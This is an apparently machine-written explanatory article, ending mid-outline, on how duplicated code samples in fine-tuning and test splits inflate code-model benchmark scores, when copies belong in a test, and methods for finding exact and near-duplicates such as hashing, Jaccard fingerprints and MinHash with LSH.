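# Duplicate examples in fine-tuning data for code models: how they inflate test scores, and what a deduplicated score shows

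## Fine-tuned code models and the problem of copied samples

A code model is a machine-learning model, now nearly always a neural network, that takes source code as input, produces it as output, or does both. Programmers use code models to complete lines of code, describe what a function does, or flag likely security holes. To measure how well a model works, researchers train it on part of their data and test it on the rest. The test score is meant to estimate how well the model will do on code that was not in its training data.

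Programmers often copy code, so a dataset collected from public projects contains many functions more than once, either word for word or with small edits. If one copy lands in the training data and another in the test data, the model can answer correctly by using code it memorized in training, and its score then overstates how well it handles new code.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the tasks

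Developers usually train a code model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a large general collection of code, using a task that needs no human labels. Typically they hide some of the tokens (the names, words and symbols into which software splits the text) and adjust the network's parameters, its internal numbers, until it predicts the hidden tokens well. In fine-tuning, they start from those parameters and train on a smaller dataset for one particular job. Each sample in that dataset, usually a function or a file, comes with the desired answer, or target. A loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the target, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance. Fine-tuning commonly runs for several epochs, or passes over the dataset, so the model trains on every sample more than once.

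The datasets used to pretrain and fine-tune a code model can differ greatly in size. Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, give the example of CodeBERT, an early pretrained code model. CodeSearchNet, its pretraining dataset, has about 6.4 million pieces of code, while Python-150, a dataset for fine-tuning it to search code, has about 92,000.

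Much of the research on fine-tuned code models uses the tasks and datasets in *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Five of its ten tasks are the most relevant to copied samples. The sizes below are rounded and are listed for the training, validation and test sets, in that order.

| Task | Input | Wanted answer | Dataset | Samples | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | A function | A short description in words | CodeSearchNet, six languages | 908,000 / 45,000 / 53,000 | Smoothed BLEU |
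| Search | A description in words | The matching function, out of many | CodeSearchNet AdvTest, Python | 252,000 / 9,600 / 19,000 | Mean reciprocal rank |
| Clone detection | Two pieces of code | Whether they do the same thing | BigCloneBench, Java | 901,000 / 415,000 / 415,000 | F1 |
| Vulnerability detection | A function | Whether it has a flaw an attacker could use | Devign, C | 22,000 / 2,700 / 2,700 | Accuracy |
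| Repair | A function with a bug | The corrected function | Bugs2Fix, Java | 99,000 / 12,000 / 12,000 | Exact match |

### Why code samples are not independent

Developers use only the training set to update the model's parameters. They use the validation set to make choices such as the epoch at which to stop, and they keep the test set for the final score. That score is the model's average mark on the test samples, (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*), where *N* is the number of test samples and *f*(*x*) is the model's mark on sample *x*.

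An average of this kind is a fair estimate of performance on future code only if the samples are independent and identically distributed. They must all come from the same distribution as the code on which people will use the tool, and drawing one must not affect which others are drawn. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) puts this condition at the centre of the problem. Copies of the same sample are not independent, so they should not count as separate observations.

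Code from public repositories fails this condition for several reasons, most of them ordinary good practice. *DéjàVu*, a 2017 paper by Cristina Lopes and colleagues (reprinted in Máj, 2023, *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*), traced the copies on GitHub, the main host of public code. GitHub lets anyone fork a project, or copy all of it with one click, and the metadata used in the paper showed an average of one fork per project. Lopes and colleagues excluded forks and still found whole projects that people had copied by other means, including a homework template that several dozen students had uploaded unchanged.

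Bundled libraries are another large source of duplicates. Many developers store the code of the libraries they depend on inside their own project, and some of those libraries contain the code of further libraries. Cordova, a framework for phone apps, includes the code of a networking library, so every project that includes Cordova also holds a copy of that library. Generated code has a similar effect without any human copying. Lopes and colleagues examined twenty randomly chosen pairs of similar but not identical Python files and found that seventeen were starter files that the web framework Django writes into each new project.

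In a widely used JavaScript dataset, Allamanis found that most of the near-identical files were either different versions of one file or configuration files that differed mainly in their settings. Merging datasets can also create duplicates that neither dataset had alone. Hernández López and colleagues give the example of a small Python function that rounds a number if it is already very close to an integer. The function is in both the Python-150 test set and CodeSearchNet, so anyone who merged the two would have it twice, even if the makers of each had carefully cleaned their own data.

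Samples can be related even when none is a copy of another. Devign's functions all come from two C projects, and Lu and colleagues shuffled them at random before splitting, so the training and test sets both contain code written by the same developers to the same conventions. In BigCloneBench, each sample is a pair of code fragments. The test set has 415,416 samples, exactly the number of pairs that 912 fragments can form, so it probably contains only 912 fragments, each used in 911 pairs. That would provide much less evidence than 415,416 independent samples.

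### One copied function, and the places where copies can lie

Suppose a developer writes this function for a phone app:

```python
def fix_level(x):
    if x < 0:
        return 0
    if x > 100:
        return 100
    return x
```

The comment above the function is "Clamp the battery level for the status bar". A second developer copies the file into another project, renames `x` to `n` and keeps the comment. The two functions are now near-duplicates, because their code differs slightly but passes a stated threshold of similarity. Without the renaming, they would be exact duplicates. Somebody then collects both projects into a dataset for summarisation, with the comments as targets, and a random split puts the first function in the training set and the second in the test set.

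Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce that comment for that code. In the test it produces the comment again and gets full marks. The code contains nothing about a battery or a status bar, so those words can only have come from the training copy. A model that had not seen the function in training might produce "Limit a number to the range 0 to 100", which is accurate, and score close to zero because the metric compares wording. In this case the copy inflates the first model's score and also causes the test to rank a remembered answer above an accurate one.

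The harm duplicates do depends on where the copies are, and Allamanis classifies them by location. In-train duplicates are within the training set. They do not reveal test answers, but the loss function counts the same function once per copy, so training favours it over functions that occur once. In-test duplicates are within the test set, where they make one question count several times. They can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the model gets that question right. Cross-set duplicates are test samples with a copy in the training set, like the second `fix_level`, so a model can get them right by recalling the copy instead of solving the problem.

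A random split can easily put copies of the same sample in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the samples go to training, a test sample with one copy elsewhere in the dataset has an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. With two copies elsewhere, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and with four it is 99.8%. Duplicates can also affect which version of the model developers keep. They normally choose the one that does best on the validation set, and if many validation samples have copies in the training set, they will tend to choose the version that has memorised most.

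### The metrics

Exact match and BLEU both compare a model's output with a reference. Exact match is the share of samples on which the two are identical, so a repair with one wrong token counts as a failure. BLEU gives partial credit for shared wording. Its usual form, BLEU-4, computes the fraction of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. BLEU scores run from 0 to 100.

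If the reference is "return the largest value in the list" and the output is "return the largest item in the list", the fractions are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 0/4. The whole score is zero because one of the fractions is zero. This happens constantly with short summaries, so researchers use smoothed versions. One common version adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except the first, which gives this output a score of about 50. BLEU scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same smoothing.

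For yes-or-no tasks such as vulnerability detection, precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. For example, if 10 of 100 functions are vulnerable and the model flags 8, of which 6 are vulnerable, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is about 67%. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 94%, but a model that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

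The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) guards against that kind of misleadingly high score by using all four outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. The model in the example has TP = 6, TN = 88, FP = 2 and FN = 4, so it scores 0.64. The model that never raises an alarm gets 0 by convention, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

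Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high a search model ranks the correct function for each query. The reciprocal rank of a query is 1 divided by the correct function's position in the model's list, and MRR is the average over all queries. If the correct functions for three queries come first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58. MRR depends heavily on the number of wrong candidates in the list. Hernández López and colleagues rank each correct function against 999 others, whereas Lu and colleagues use their entire test set of about 19,000.

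Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing at random among ten options. Lower perplexity is better, so copies in the test set lower it, whereas they raise the other metrics.

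### Memorisation and generalisation

Memorisation means answering correctly because the sample, or a copy of it, was in the training data. Generalisation means answering correctly on samples that differ from those in training, but the term is vague until someone specifies how they differ. They may be new functions from familiar projects, or they may come from new projects, a later period or programs with a new purpose. Devign's random split tests only the first of these. POJ-104, a collection of student programs for 104 exercises, tests the last, because Lu and colleagues kept 24 of the exercises entirely out of training and validation.

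When Lu and colleagues replaced the names of functions and variables in a Python code search test with neutral labels, without changing what the programs did, CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.869 to 0.507. Much of the earlier score had depended on names that resembled the query.

Memorisation and generalisation both come in degrees. A model that was trained on forty slightly different functions like `fix_level` and then summarises a forty-first is doing something between copying one sample and working out the answer afresh. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) describes attacks that try to make a fine-tuned model reproduce its training samples. After one epoch, the model had memorised 55% of the samples chosen for the attack, and the share grew with each further epoch. Repetition within the data also mattered. When the target was StarCoder2-3B, a model with three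 billion parameters, the attack extracted under 5% of the samples that occurred only once. Some of the successful extractions probably didn't depend on memorisation, since a few samples had endings that a model could easily infer from the text before them.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) instead alters inputs slightly and measures how far performance falls. StarCoder's sensitivity score reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Scores also varied by task, with summarisation below 0.3 and writing software tests between 0.4 and 0.7. This is indirect evidence of memorisation, because a brittle model can fail on an altered input even if it was never trained on the original. Neither study supports a clean division between models that memorise and models that generalise.

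### From a map of GitHub to pretrained models

Lopes and colleagues published a map of GitHub in 2017 and found that 70% of the files they examined were copies of others. They were mainly worried about statistical studies of software. Allamanis studied the same problem in machine learning, checking ten datasets that researchers were using for code models. He showed that duplicates shared between training and test sets could, in the worst case, double a reported score. The models he tested each learned a single task from a single dataset. Hernández López and colleagues recount that the field moved, with CodeBERT, to models that developers pretrain once and fine-tune for many tasks. In the same years, it became common for dataset makers to remove copies before release. This solved only part of the problem, because a test sample that is absent from the fine-tuning data may still have been in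 the pretraining data.

Most direct experiments on copies in fine-tuning data use CodeBERT, CodeT5 or close relatives such as GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder. CodeBERT is an encoder with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. It turns code into numbers that a further layer can use to classify or rank the code. CodeT5 has a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder, which writes text or code. Its developers pretrained it on 8.35 million pieces of code, according to *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), partly by having it recover hidden variable and function names.

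These models are small by present standards. StarCoder2-3B has 24 times as many parameters as CodeBERT, and the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 are far larger still. Copied answers can leak into a test whatever the model's size, but the number of points they add may well depend on it, so results from CodeBERT or CodeT5 are weak evidence of how much a far larger model would gain.

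## Deciding whether copies belong in the test

Removing copies from a test set is not always right. Allamanis, whose paper mainly warns about duplicates, first asks what code the tool will have to work on once people use it. He calls this code the true data distribution. If it will contain no copies of the training samples, the test should contain none either. But if users will keep giving the tool code it was trained on, a test without copies leaves out part of the job.

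### What the tool meets in use

Allamanis gives code completion as an example of a use in which the model does not encounter copies of its training data. A completion tool suggests the next token while a developer types. Developers who want code that already exists paste the whole block, so the tool never has to predict it token by token. A test set with cross-set duplicates makes the model predict such code anyway. The argument also applies to a company that trains a completion model on its own codebase, because the tool still works on lines that nobody has written yet.

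Whether copies belong in the test depends on how people use code completion, which is no longer only for the next token. *Codev-Bench* (2024) drew on usage data from a commercial completion product. About 69% of completions were for general code statements, but developers often relied on such assistants for larger blocks too. Someone who lets the tool write a whole function may get one they would otherwise have pasted from another project. Some copies would then be part of normal use, though probably far fewer than a random split produces.

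Allamanis's opposite example is a tool that makes obfuscated programs readable. Many websites minify their JavaScript, using software that shortens it partly by replacing local variable names with single letters. JsNice, a tool from SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, predicts readable names to replace them. In the lab's example, a function with the parameters `a`, `b` and `c` calls `b.open('GET', a, false)` and then `b.send(c)`. JsNice renames the parameters `fileUrl`, `req` and `message`.

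Allamanis tested JsNice on the assumption that its users submit new code. The makers of JsNice told him in personal correspondence that this was often not so. Submissions frequently contained bundled parts of other projects and libraries, and because developers use different versions of the common libraries, JsNice had to train and test on all the versions. Allamanis agreed that if the job is to match code to something the model has at least partly seen before, the dataset with duplicates represents the true distribution. He kept his own experiment as a test of the other job, naming variables in new code. A tool used for both jobs can therefore need one test with duplicates and another without them.

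Studies of the web make the observation about libraries plausible. A bundler merges a site's own code and the libraries it depends on into one or a few files, called bundles. *Jack-in-the-box* (2023) found bundles on 40% of websites, and *D-Bundlr* (Xu, Turcotte and Staicu, 2026) reports that a typical bundle mixes several libraries with the site's own code.

### The case for keeping copies

The best argument for keeping copies is that the score on a fair sample of what users submit, copies included, predicts how well the tool will do for them on average. Removing the copies would give rare code too much weight and make a useful tool look poor. A security analyst who gets the right names for a standard library function saves the same amount of work whether the model recalled or inferred them.

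Lacomis, Yin, Allamanis and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *DIRE* for a tool that recovers variable names in decompiled code. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into something like source code, but the original names are usually gone. The team compiled C projects from GitHub, removed duplicate programs and split the rest at random. Many functions still occurred in both the training and the test set, often because different programs included the same library. The team left them in, arguing that people who analyse compiled programs do meet known libraries. Researchers who fine-tuned a model to summarise decompiled code also kept copies in their main score.

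DIRE recovered 74.3% of the names exactly. Lacomis and colleagues also split the test functions by whether the whole function body appeared in training. DIRE recovered 85.5% of the names in functions that appeared in training and 35.3% in those that did not. Given these three figures, about 78% of the names in the test must have come from functions in the training set.

The prediction of average performance holds only if that 78% is also the share that users meet. For a user who meets known functions at a rate *q*, and for whom both kinds of function are as hard as they were in the test, the expected accuracy is:

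*q* × 85.5% + (1 − *q*) × 35.3%

At a rate of 50% this gives about 60%, and at 20% about 45%. An analyst studying malware written from scratch might be near the bottom of that range, and one studying an old program full of open-source libraries near the top. Lacomis and colleagues give a good reason to expect some known functions, but that is not a measurement of how many.

Such measurements are rare, and a dataset's duplication rate is a poor substitute because it depends heavily on how people built the dataset. Allamanis examined two Java datasets with duplication factors of 4.7% and 68.7%. The duplication factor is the share of samples that would be removed if only one were kept from each group of duplicates. The first dataset holds whole files from a small set of projects, and the second holds single functions. Neither figure shows how often a Java developer will ask a tool about copied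 code. Labelling can create copies too. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that most of the duplicates in D2A, a collection of C functions with and without security flaws, came from the labelling process, so a developer using a vulnerability detector would never meet those copies at that rate.

Logs of real use would settle whether copies belong in the test for a particular tool. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) recounts an evaluation of completion tools on 7,157 real requests, which showed that tests on artificial requests gave unrealistic scores. It also describes live trials in which a model trained on completions that programmers had accepted did better than one trained on nearly a million stored source files. Most researchers have no access to such logs, so they should at least state the rate of copies in their test set as an assumption.

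### The case for removing them

One reason to remove copies from the test is that a lookup can handle them without a neural network. If a function comes from a public library, software can identify the library and fetch the original source, with its names and comments.

Existing tools can do this. In *Insecure Ingredients?*, Swierzy, Ohm and Meier (2025) built Aletheia to find out which versions of JavaScript packages websites use. It ignores the names in the code, turns runs of 27 consecutive structural tokens into short fingerprints, and compares these with an index of 7,213 packages. It identified the correct version in 82% of cases on bundles from real websites. The tool of Xu and colleagues also replaces the library code in a bundle with the original source. It found 34,445 instances of known libraries in bundles from the 100,000 most popular websites.

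The same studies show that lookup is far from a complete solution. Aletheia needs a list of the packages in a bundle before it can determine their versions, so the 82% does not cover recognising the packages. Many packages in the bundles were private, so the index did not include them. Swierzy and colleagues inspected ten bundles with errors, and in seven the errors involved versions that differed only slightly. The 34,445 instances that Xu and colleagues found came from just 63 libraries, and their tool uses a fine-tuned model to recognise some of them. A model that handles unlisted libraries and slightly altered versions without an index would be useful.

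The lookup argument therefore shows only that a high score on copies is no reason to choose a model until someone has compared it with a simple lookup. It doesn't show that copies never come up in actual use, or that a model's answers on them are worthless. Allamanis recommends including a lookup baseline, for example one that finds the most similar training samples and reuses their answers. If the baseline does surprisingly well compared with the usual models, the dataset probably has a duplication problem.

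A second reason is that readers usually take a test score as a measure of skill on new code, whatever the paper says about its test set. Someone who read DIRE's 74.3% that way would expect more than twice the accuracy the tool had on functions absent from training. A careful description of the test set helps only those who read it, and other papers will copy the headline figure into their comparisons.

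On balance, the score without copies is the better default. Keeping copies in the test makes sense only if researchers know how much of the code users submit is copied, and they seldom do. The score without copies is informative whatever that proportion is. JsNice is an exception because its makers could see what people submitted. Even for a tool like that, the score without copies is needed to estimate how well it would work for users with a different mix of code.

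### Similar code with opposite answers

So far a copy has been something that helps the model, because the right answer for the copy is also right for the original. In vulnerability detection this can fail. Consider a loop from a C function that copies `n` items into `dst`, which has room for exactly `n`:

```c
for (i = 0; i <= n; i++)
    dst[i] = src[i];
```

The loop runs once too often and writes past the end of `dst`, a kind of error that attackers can sometimes exploit. The patch changes `<=` to `<`. Allamanis's duplicate detector compares only names and literal values, so it would give the two versions the highest possible similarity, even though only the unpatched one is vulnerable. If the vulnerable version is in the training set and the patched one in the test set, a model that recalls the training answer gets the test sample wrong. This near-duplicate lowers the score, whereas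 the two versions of `fix_level` raised it.

A rule that removes samples by similarity alone would delete one version from each such pair. The test would then lose its best evidence of whether the model reacts to the flaw or to the surrounding code. Croft and colleagues avoided this by counting two similar functions as duplicates only if they had the same label.

Tests that keep pairs of vulnerable and patched functions show how much would be lost by removing them. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave a model credit for a pair only if it flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the patched one. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, got between 6% and 25% of pairs right across six sets of pairs. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25%. In one set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged both functions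 in 82% of pairs and got only 11% of pairs right, but it had the highest F1 of the seven, at 0.67. F1 treats the two functions as separate samples, so a model that flags nearly everything can score well.

Cichoń and Dmitruk did not fine-tune these models, so copies in fine-tuning data cannot explain the result. The models tended to classify both functions in a pair the same way, which suggests that their output depended on the text the two had in common. Yet a simple classifier using some of the models' internal activations could often tell the two apart, ranking the vulnerable function above its patch in 78% of pairs of similar length.

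Fine-tuned models also struggle to tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. In *PatchCon* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned CodeBERT judged about 5% of pairs correctly. Giving the model pairs of functions as input raised this to 9%, and preserving the parts of long functions that matter for the vulnerability raised it to 24%. Adding a training objective that pushes vulnerable and patched functions apart raised it to 27%. Near-duplicates with opposite labels were useful for training here, so deleting them from the training set would also have a drawback.

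The split still has to keep each pair together. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) applies this rule to models that learn from a few examples in the prompt. If either function of a pair is among the examples, neither may be in the test. The paper also excludes any test function whose code is identical to an example. The same rule suits fine-tuning. Both functions of a pair go on the same side of the split, and copies with the same label count as duplicates, as usual.

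### Making the choice

Anyone who has to run an evaluation can make the decision in five steps, preferably before seeing any scores.

1. **Name the use.** Write down who will give the tool what code, and when. Summarising functions that a developer has just written is a different use from documenting a ten-year-old codebase, where `fix_level` may turn up in a dozen places.

2. **Choose the unit.** Look for copies of the thing about which the user wants an answer, such as a function or a file. Allamanis looked for copied files and accepted that a new file may contain a few pasted lines, since a tool that predicts variable types will meet such files in practice. For vulnerability detection, keep each function with its patch and score them as a pair as well as separately.

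3. **Choose the main score.** Use the score without cross-set duplicates if the tool is for new code, or if nobody knows how often its users will meet copies. Use the score with copies only if there is evidence about that rate, for instance from usage logs or a sample of submissions.

4. **Report both scores.** Add the share of test samples that have a copy in the training set, and the score on those samples alone. Readers can then work out the expected score for their own mix of code, as with DIRE above.

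5. **State what each score measures.** The score with copies estimates average performance for users who meet copies as often as the test set does. The score without them covers samples that have no copy in training under the definition of a copy that the evaluators used. DIRE's 35.3%, for example, is for functions whose whole body matched none in the training set. Functions with small edits could still be among them, so its accuracy on entirely unfamiliar code may be lower.

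## Finding exact and near-duplicates

Evaluators need a list of the test samples that have a copy in the training set before they can report one score with those samples and one without. To build it, they usually choose what to compare, strip out differences that don't matter, match identical code, and then search the rest for similar code. *Code2Doc* (2025), which describes a dataset for training models to document functions, follows this order.

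### Choosing the unit

Evaluators have to search for duplicates at the same level as their samples, whether functions or files. Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automated Program Repair*, a review of software that fixes bugs, that most deduplication for code models is done at the file level. Two files can be mostly different and still contain the same function, for example because developers in two projects adapted the same Stack Overflow answer. If the samples are functions, a search for copied files misses that duplicate.

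A search for copied functions also misses smaller copies, since two different functions can share a block of lines. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured similar overlap between files in 306 public repositories. After deduplication, a median of 4.5% of a repository's source code was still in passages of at least 128 bytes that also occurred in its other files. Finding such passages requires comparing windows, which are overlapping runs of text of a fixed length. This method suits a repair model whose input is a few buggy lines and their surroundings, but it flags too much for a model that works on whole functions, because unrelated functions often contain the same standard loop or error check.

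A search for duplicates should compare only the code, not the target label. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found functions that appeared twice in the BigVul dataset with contradictory labels. Software that compared code and label together would treat these copies as different samples. It is safer to match on the code and then check whether the labels agree.

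### Stripping what hides copies

Hashing finds identical code with the least computation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length number. Identical texts always get the same number, and different texts almost never do. The software computes one hash per sample and looks for repeats, so doubling the data only doubles the work. But changing even one space changes the hash, so this method misses copies that are nearly identical.

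Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) built DiverseVul, a large dataset of C and C++ functions with and without security flaws. They removed functions with repeated hashes but did not normalise the code first. Ding and colleagues later split the dataset at random and compared the functions again, ignoring formatting. They found that 3.3% of the vulnerable functions in the test set had an identical copy in the training set, mainly because the same code with different spacing had produced different hashes. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, they deleted spaces, tabs and line breaks before hashing, and the same check found no copies.

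Text that dataset makers add can also make duplicates harder to find. In the VulRepair dataset, which people use to train models to repair vulnerabilities, every function begins with a tag for its type of weakness. The dataset combines two older ones that contain many of the same functions but sometimes tag them differently. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) removed duplicates within the training and test sets, then compared the two sets. With the tags in place, they found 796 samples in both, or 49% of the distinct test samples. When they ignored the tags, they found 923, or 58%. Duplicates within the training set also rose, from 1,593 to 1,858. Yadav and Wilson put the tags back after the comparison, so the model's input did not change.

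It is also possible to strip too much. In Python, indentation is part of the program:

```python
def add_up(items):
    total = 0
    for x in items:
        total += x
    return total
```

If the last line were indented one step further, the function would return after the first item, but deleting all spacing makes the two versions identical. Removing comments by searching for their opening marks is also risky, because the `//` that starts a comment in C or Java also occurs in web addresses inside strings. A lexer, the part of a compiler that splits code into tokens, avoids both problems because it recognises comments and strings correctly and, for Python, outputs changes of indentation as tokens.

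Exact matching misses any copy with one changed token, even after careful normalisation. Chopra collected every version of every file in the 306 repositories. In a typical repository, these versions totalled 19 times the size of the current code, and exact matching removed almost none of them because each edit had produced a slightly different file. Vulnerability datasets have the same problem, since their makers often collect functions from successive versions of one project.

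### Token fingerprints

Allamanis looked for near-duplicates with a method adapted from SourcererCC, a tool for finding copied code. The method extracts each file's identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and literals (fixed values such as `100` or `"GET"`). From these tokens it builds two fingerprints, a set that lists each distinct token once and a multiset that also records how often each token occurs.

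The software then compares fingerprints using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens two sets share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For multisets, the numerator sums the smaller of each token's two counts, and the denominator sums the larger. Two files count as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets. Allamanis excluded files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens.

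Suppose two functions have 10 distinct tokens each and share 9 of them. They have 11 distinct tokens between them, so their set similarity is 9/11, or 0.82, and they pass that test. If they share only 8, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67, and they fail. Renaming two identifiers can therefore hide a copy of a function this size. A copy of a longer function can have more renamed identifiers and still pass. If the function has 50 distinct tokens and the copy changes five of them, the similarity is 45/55, or 0.82.

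Comparing multisets can make the test even stricter. Suppose the two functions that share 9 tokens each contain 25 identifiers and literals, counting repeats, and differ only in one renamed variable that occurs five times. Their multisets then share 20 occurrences out of 30, a similarity of 0.67, so the pair fails even though its sets were similar enough.

The two versions of `fix_level` would also fail. Their sets share three of five distinct tokens, and the function is far below the minimum of 20 tokens. Allamanis designed the method for whole files, where the minimum removes little of interest. In a dataset of functions, it could exclude a large share of the samples. Evaluators who keep the minimum should at least run an exact match on the short functions and report how many there are.

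The detector also assumes that similarity is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, it puts all three in one cluster. This assumption speeds up the search but is not always true. If A and B differ in one of 10 tokens, and B and C differ in another, both pairs pass the set test at 0.82, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.67. Allamanis found that the assumption did not harm accuracy on whole files. The risk is greater for short functions that follow a common pattern, where a chain of small differences can connect samples that have little in common. *Code2Doc* avoids such chains by going through the functions one at a time and comparing each only with those it has already kept, so the result depends on the order of the functions.

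For a test set, it is safest to record direct matches between test and training samples separately from matches through a chain. A direct match is good evidence that the training data contained the answer. Evidence from a match through several intermediate samples is much weaker, so someone should read a few of those pairs before removing any.

Comparing every pair is slow for a large dataset. Allamanis's software took five hours on a 16-core machine to find the duplicates among 112,000 JavaScript files, which form about 6.3 billion pairs. Ten times as many files would form a hundred times as many pairs and take about three weeks. But finding cross-set duplicates only requires comparing test samples with training samples. For Devign, that is about 59 million pairs, which would take roughly three minutes at the same speed. Many fine-tuning datasets are small enough for this direct approach.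 CodeSearchNet would need 48 billion comparisons and about a day and a half, though comparing each language separately would take much less time.

### MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing

The usual method for larger collections is MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH). MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity from short summaries of the samples, and LSH limits the comparisons to pairs that are likely to match.

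The software cuts each sample into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few tokens. It applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two samples have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the share of their distinct shingles that are in both samples. This is because each distinct shingle across the two samples is equally likely to have the smallest hash. If that shingle is in both samples, the results match, and otherwise they differ.

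One hash function gives only a match or a mismatch, so the software uses many and estimates similarity as the fraction that match. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023), an account of the method by a project that builds open code models, gives an example with five hash functions. The sentences "Deduplication is so much fun!" and "Deduplication is so much fun and easy!" share three of their five distinct three-word shingles, a similarity of 0.6. Their MinHashes agree in four places out of five, which gives an estimate of 0.8. With 256 hash functions, the typical error is about 0.02 for a true similarity of 0.85.

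LSH then avoids comparing all pairs. The software divides each sample's list of MinHashes into bands and makes a pair a candidate if all the values in at least one band are the same. For a pair with similarity *s*, and with *b* bands of *r* values each, the chance of this is:

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

The choice of bands matters a great deal. *UltraData-Code* (2026), which describes preparing billions of code files for pretraining, used 17 bands of 15 values. The table compares this with 32 bands of 8, which use almost the same number of hash functions.

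| True similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate, 17 bands of 15 | Chance of becoming a candidate, 32 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 98% | almost 100% |

With 17 bands of 15 hashes, more than half of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8 never become candidates. *UltraData-Code* required two or three matching bands for some file types, which makes it even less likely that such a pair becomes a candidate. Missing some copies is acceptable when shrinking a huge pretraining collection. In a test set, however, each missed copy still counts toward the deduplicated score, so it is better to use more and shorter bands, even though this produces more candidates to check.

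Developers of code models have used a range of settings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *aiXcoder-7B*, removed exact duplicates from the data for a code completion model, then applied MinHash with 256 hash functions and a Jaccard threshold of 0.85. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, searched for candidate pairs at 0.85 but accepted them as near-duplicates only above 0.90. With the lower search threshold, LSH misses fewer of the pairs above 0.90.

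Using different thresholds within the training set and between training and evaluation data also makes sense. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a threshold of 0.95 for two training samples and 0.80 if either sample belonged to an evaluation. The software computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. This removes estimation errors among the candidates, but the report acknowledges that it cannot recover pairs that LSH never retrieved.

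Cost is rarely an obstacle to deduplication. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* reports deduplicating 1.4 terabytes in just under four hours on rented machines at $15 an hour, or about $60. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

Shingle length determines which mistakes are most common. BigCode found many false positives with single tokens and far fewer with runs of five. Two unrelated functions may well use the same common names and keywords, but rarely in the same order. But longer shingles also make the similarity score more sensitive to edits, because each token is part of several shingles. A function of 100 tokens has 96 five-token shingles. If they are all distinct, one isolated change affects at most five of them and leaves a similarity of at least 91/101, or 0.90. Renaming a variable that occurs in five well-separated places changes 25 shingles,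 and the similarity falls to 71/121, or 0.59, which is below every threshold mentioned above.

### Copies with new names

*SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) shows that MinHash misses many renamed copies in real code. The paper describes an index of 341 million functions, methods and classes. The indexing software turns each one into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of the code fit together, and deletes all identifier names and literal values. It then hashes what remains, so definitions with the same structure get the same hash.

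A sample of 100,000 Python and JavaScript files contained definitions whose structure occurred more than 100 times in the whole collection. Only 27% of these definitions were byte-for-byte identical, and the other 73% differed in their names or literals. Of those that differed, 88% had a similarity below 0.7 to every other member of their group, measured on five-token shingles. A MinHash search with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore miss about 64% of these repeated definitions.

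That does not mean 64% of them should be removed from a test. Pennino and colleagues read 60 non-identical pairs and found that all were boilerplate, such as constructors and short functions that return one stored value. In 82% of the pairs, the two functions called the same library functions with different variable names. Developers often write such code independently, so for some tools it belongs in the test.

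Ignoring names also creates false matches. The hash would correctly match the two versions of `fix_level`, but it would also match them to a function that limits a number to between 10 and 50. Pennino and colleagues searched their index for the solutions to two sets of programming exercises. They read all 15 solutions with a match in one set and found that 10 of the matches did the same task. In the other set, they read 50 and found that 39 did the same task. The remaining matches were generic one-line functions. A minimum function size would remove many of these, and a person can read the rest.

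A useful compromise is to run both a name-blind search and an ordinary one, then examine the pairs that only the name-blind search finds. If most are long functions with renamed variables, the ordinary detector is missing real copies. The ordinary detector is probably strict enough if most are one-line functions.

### Embedding search

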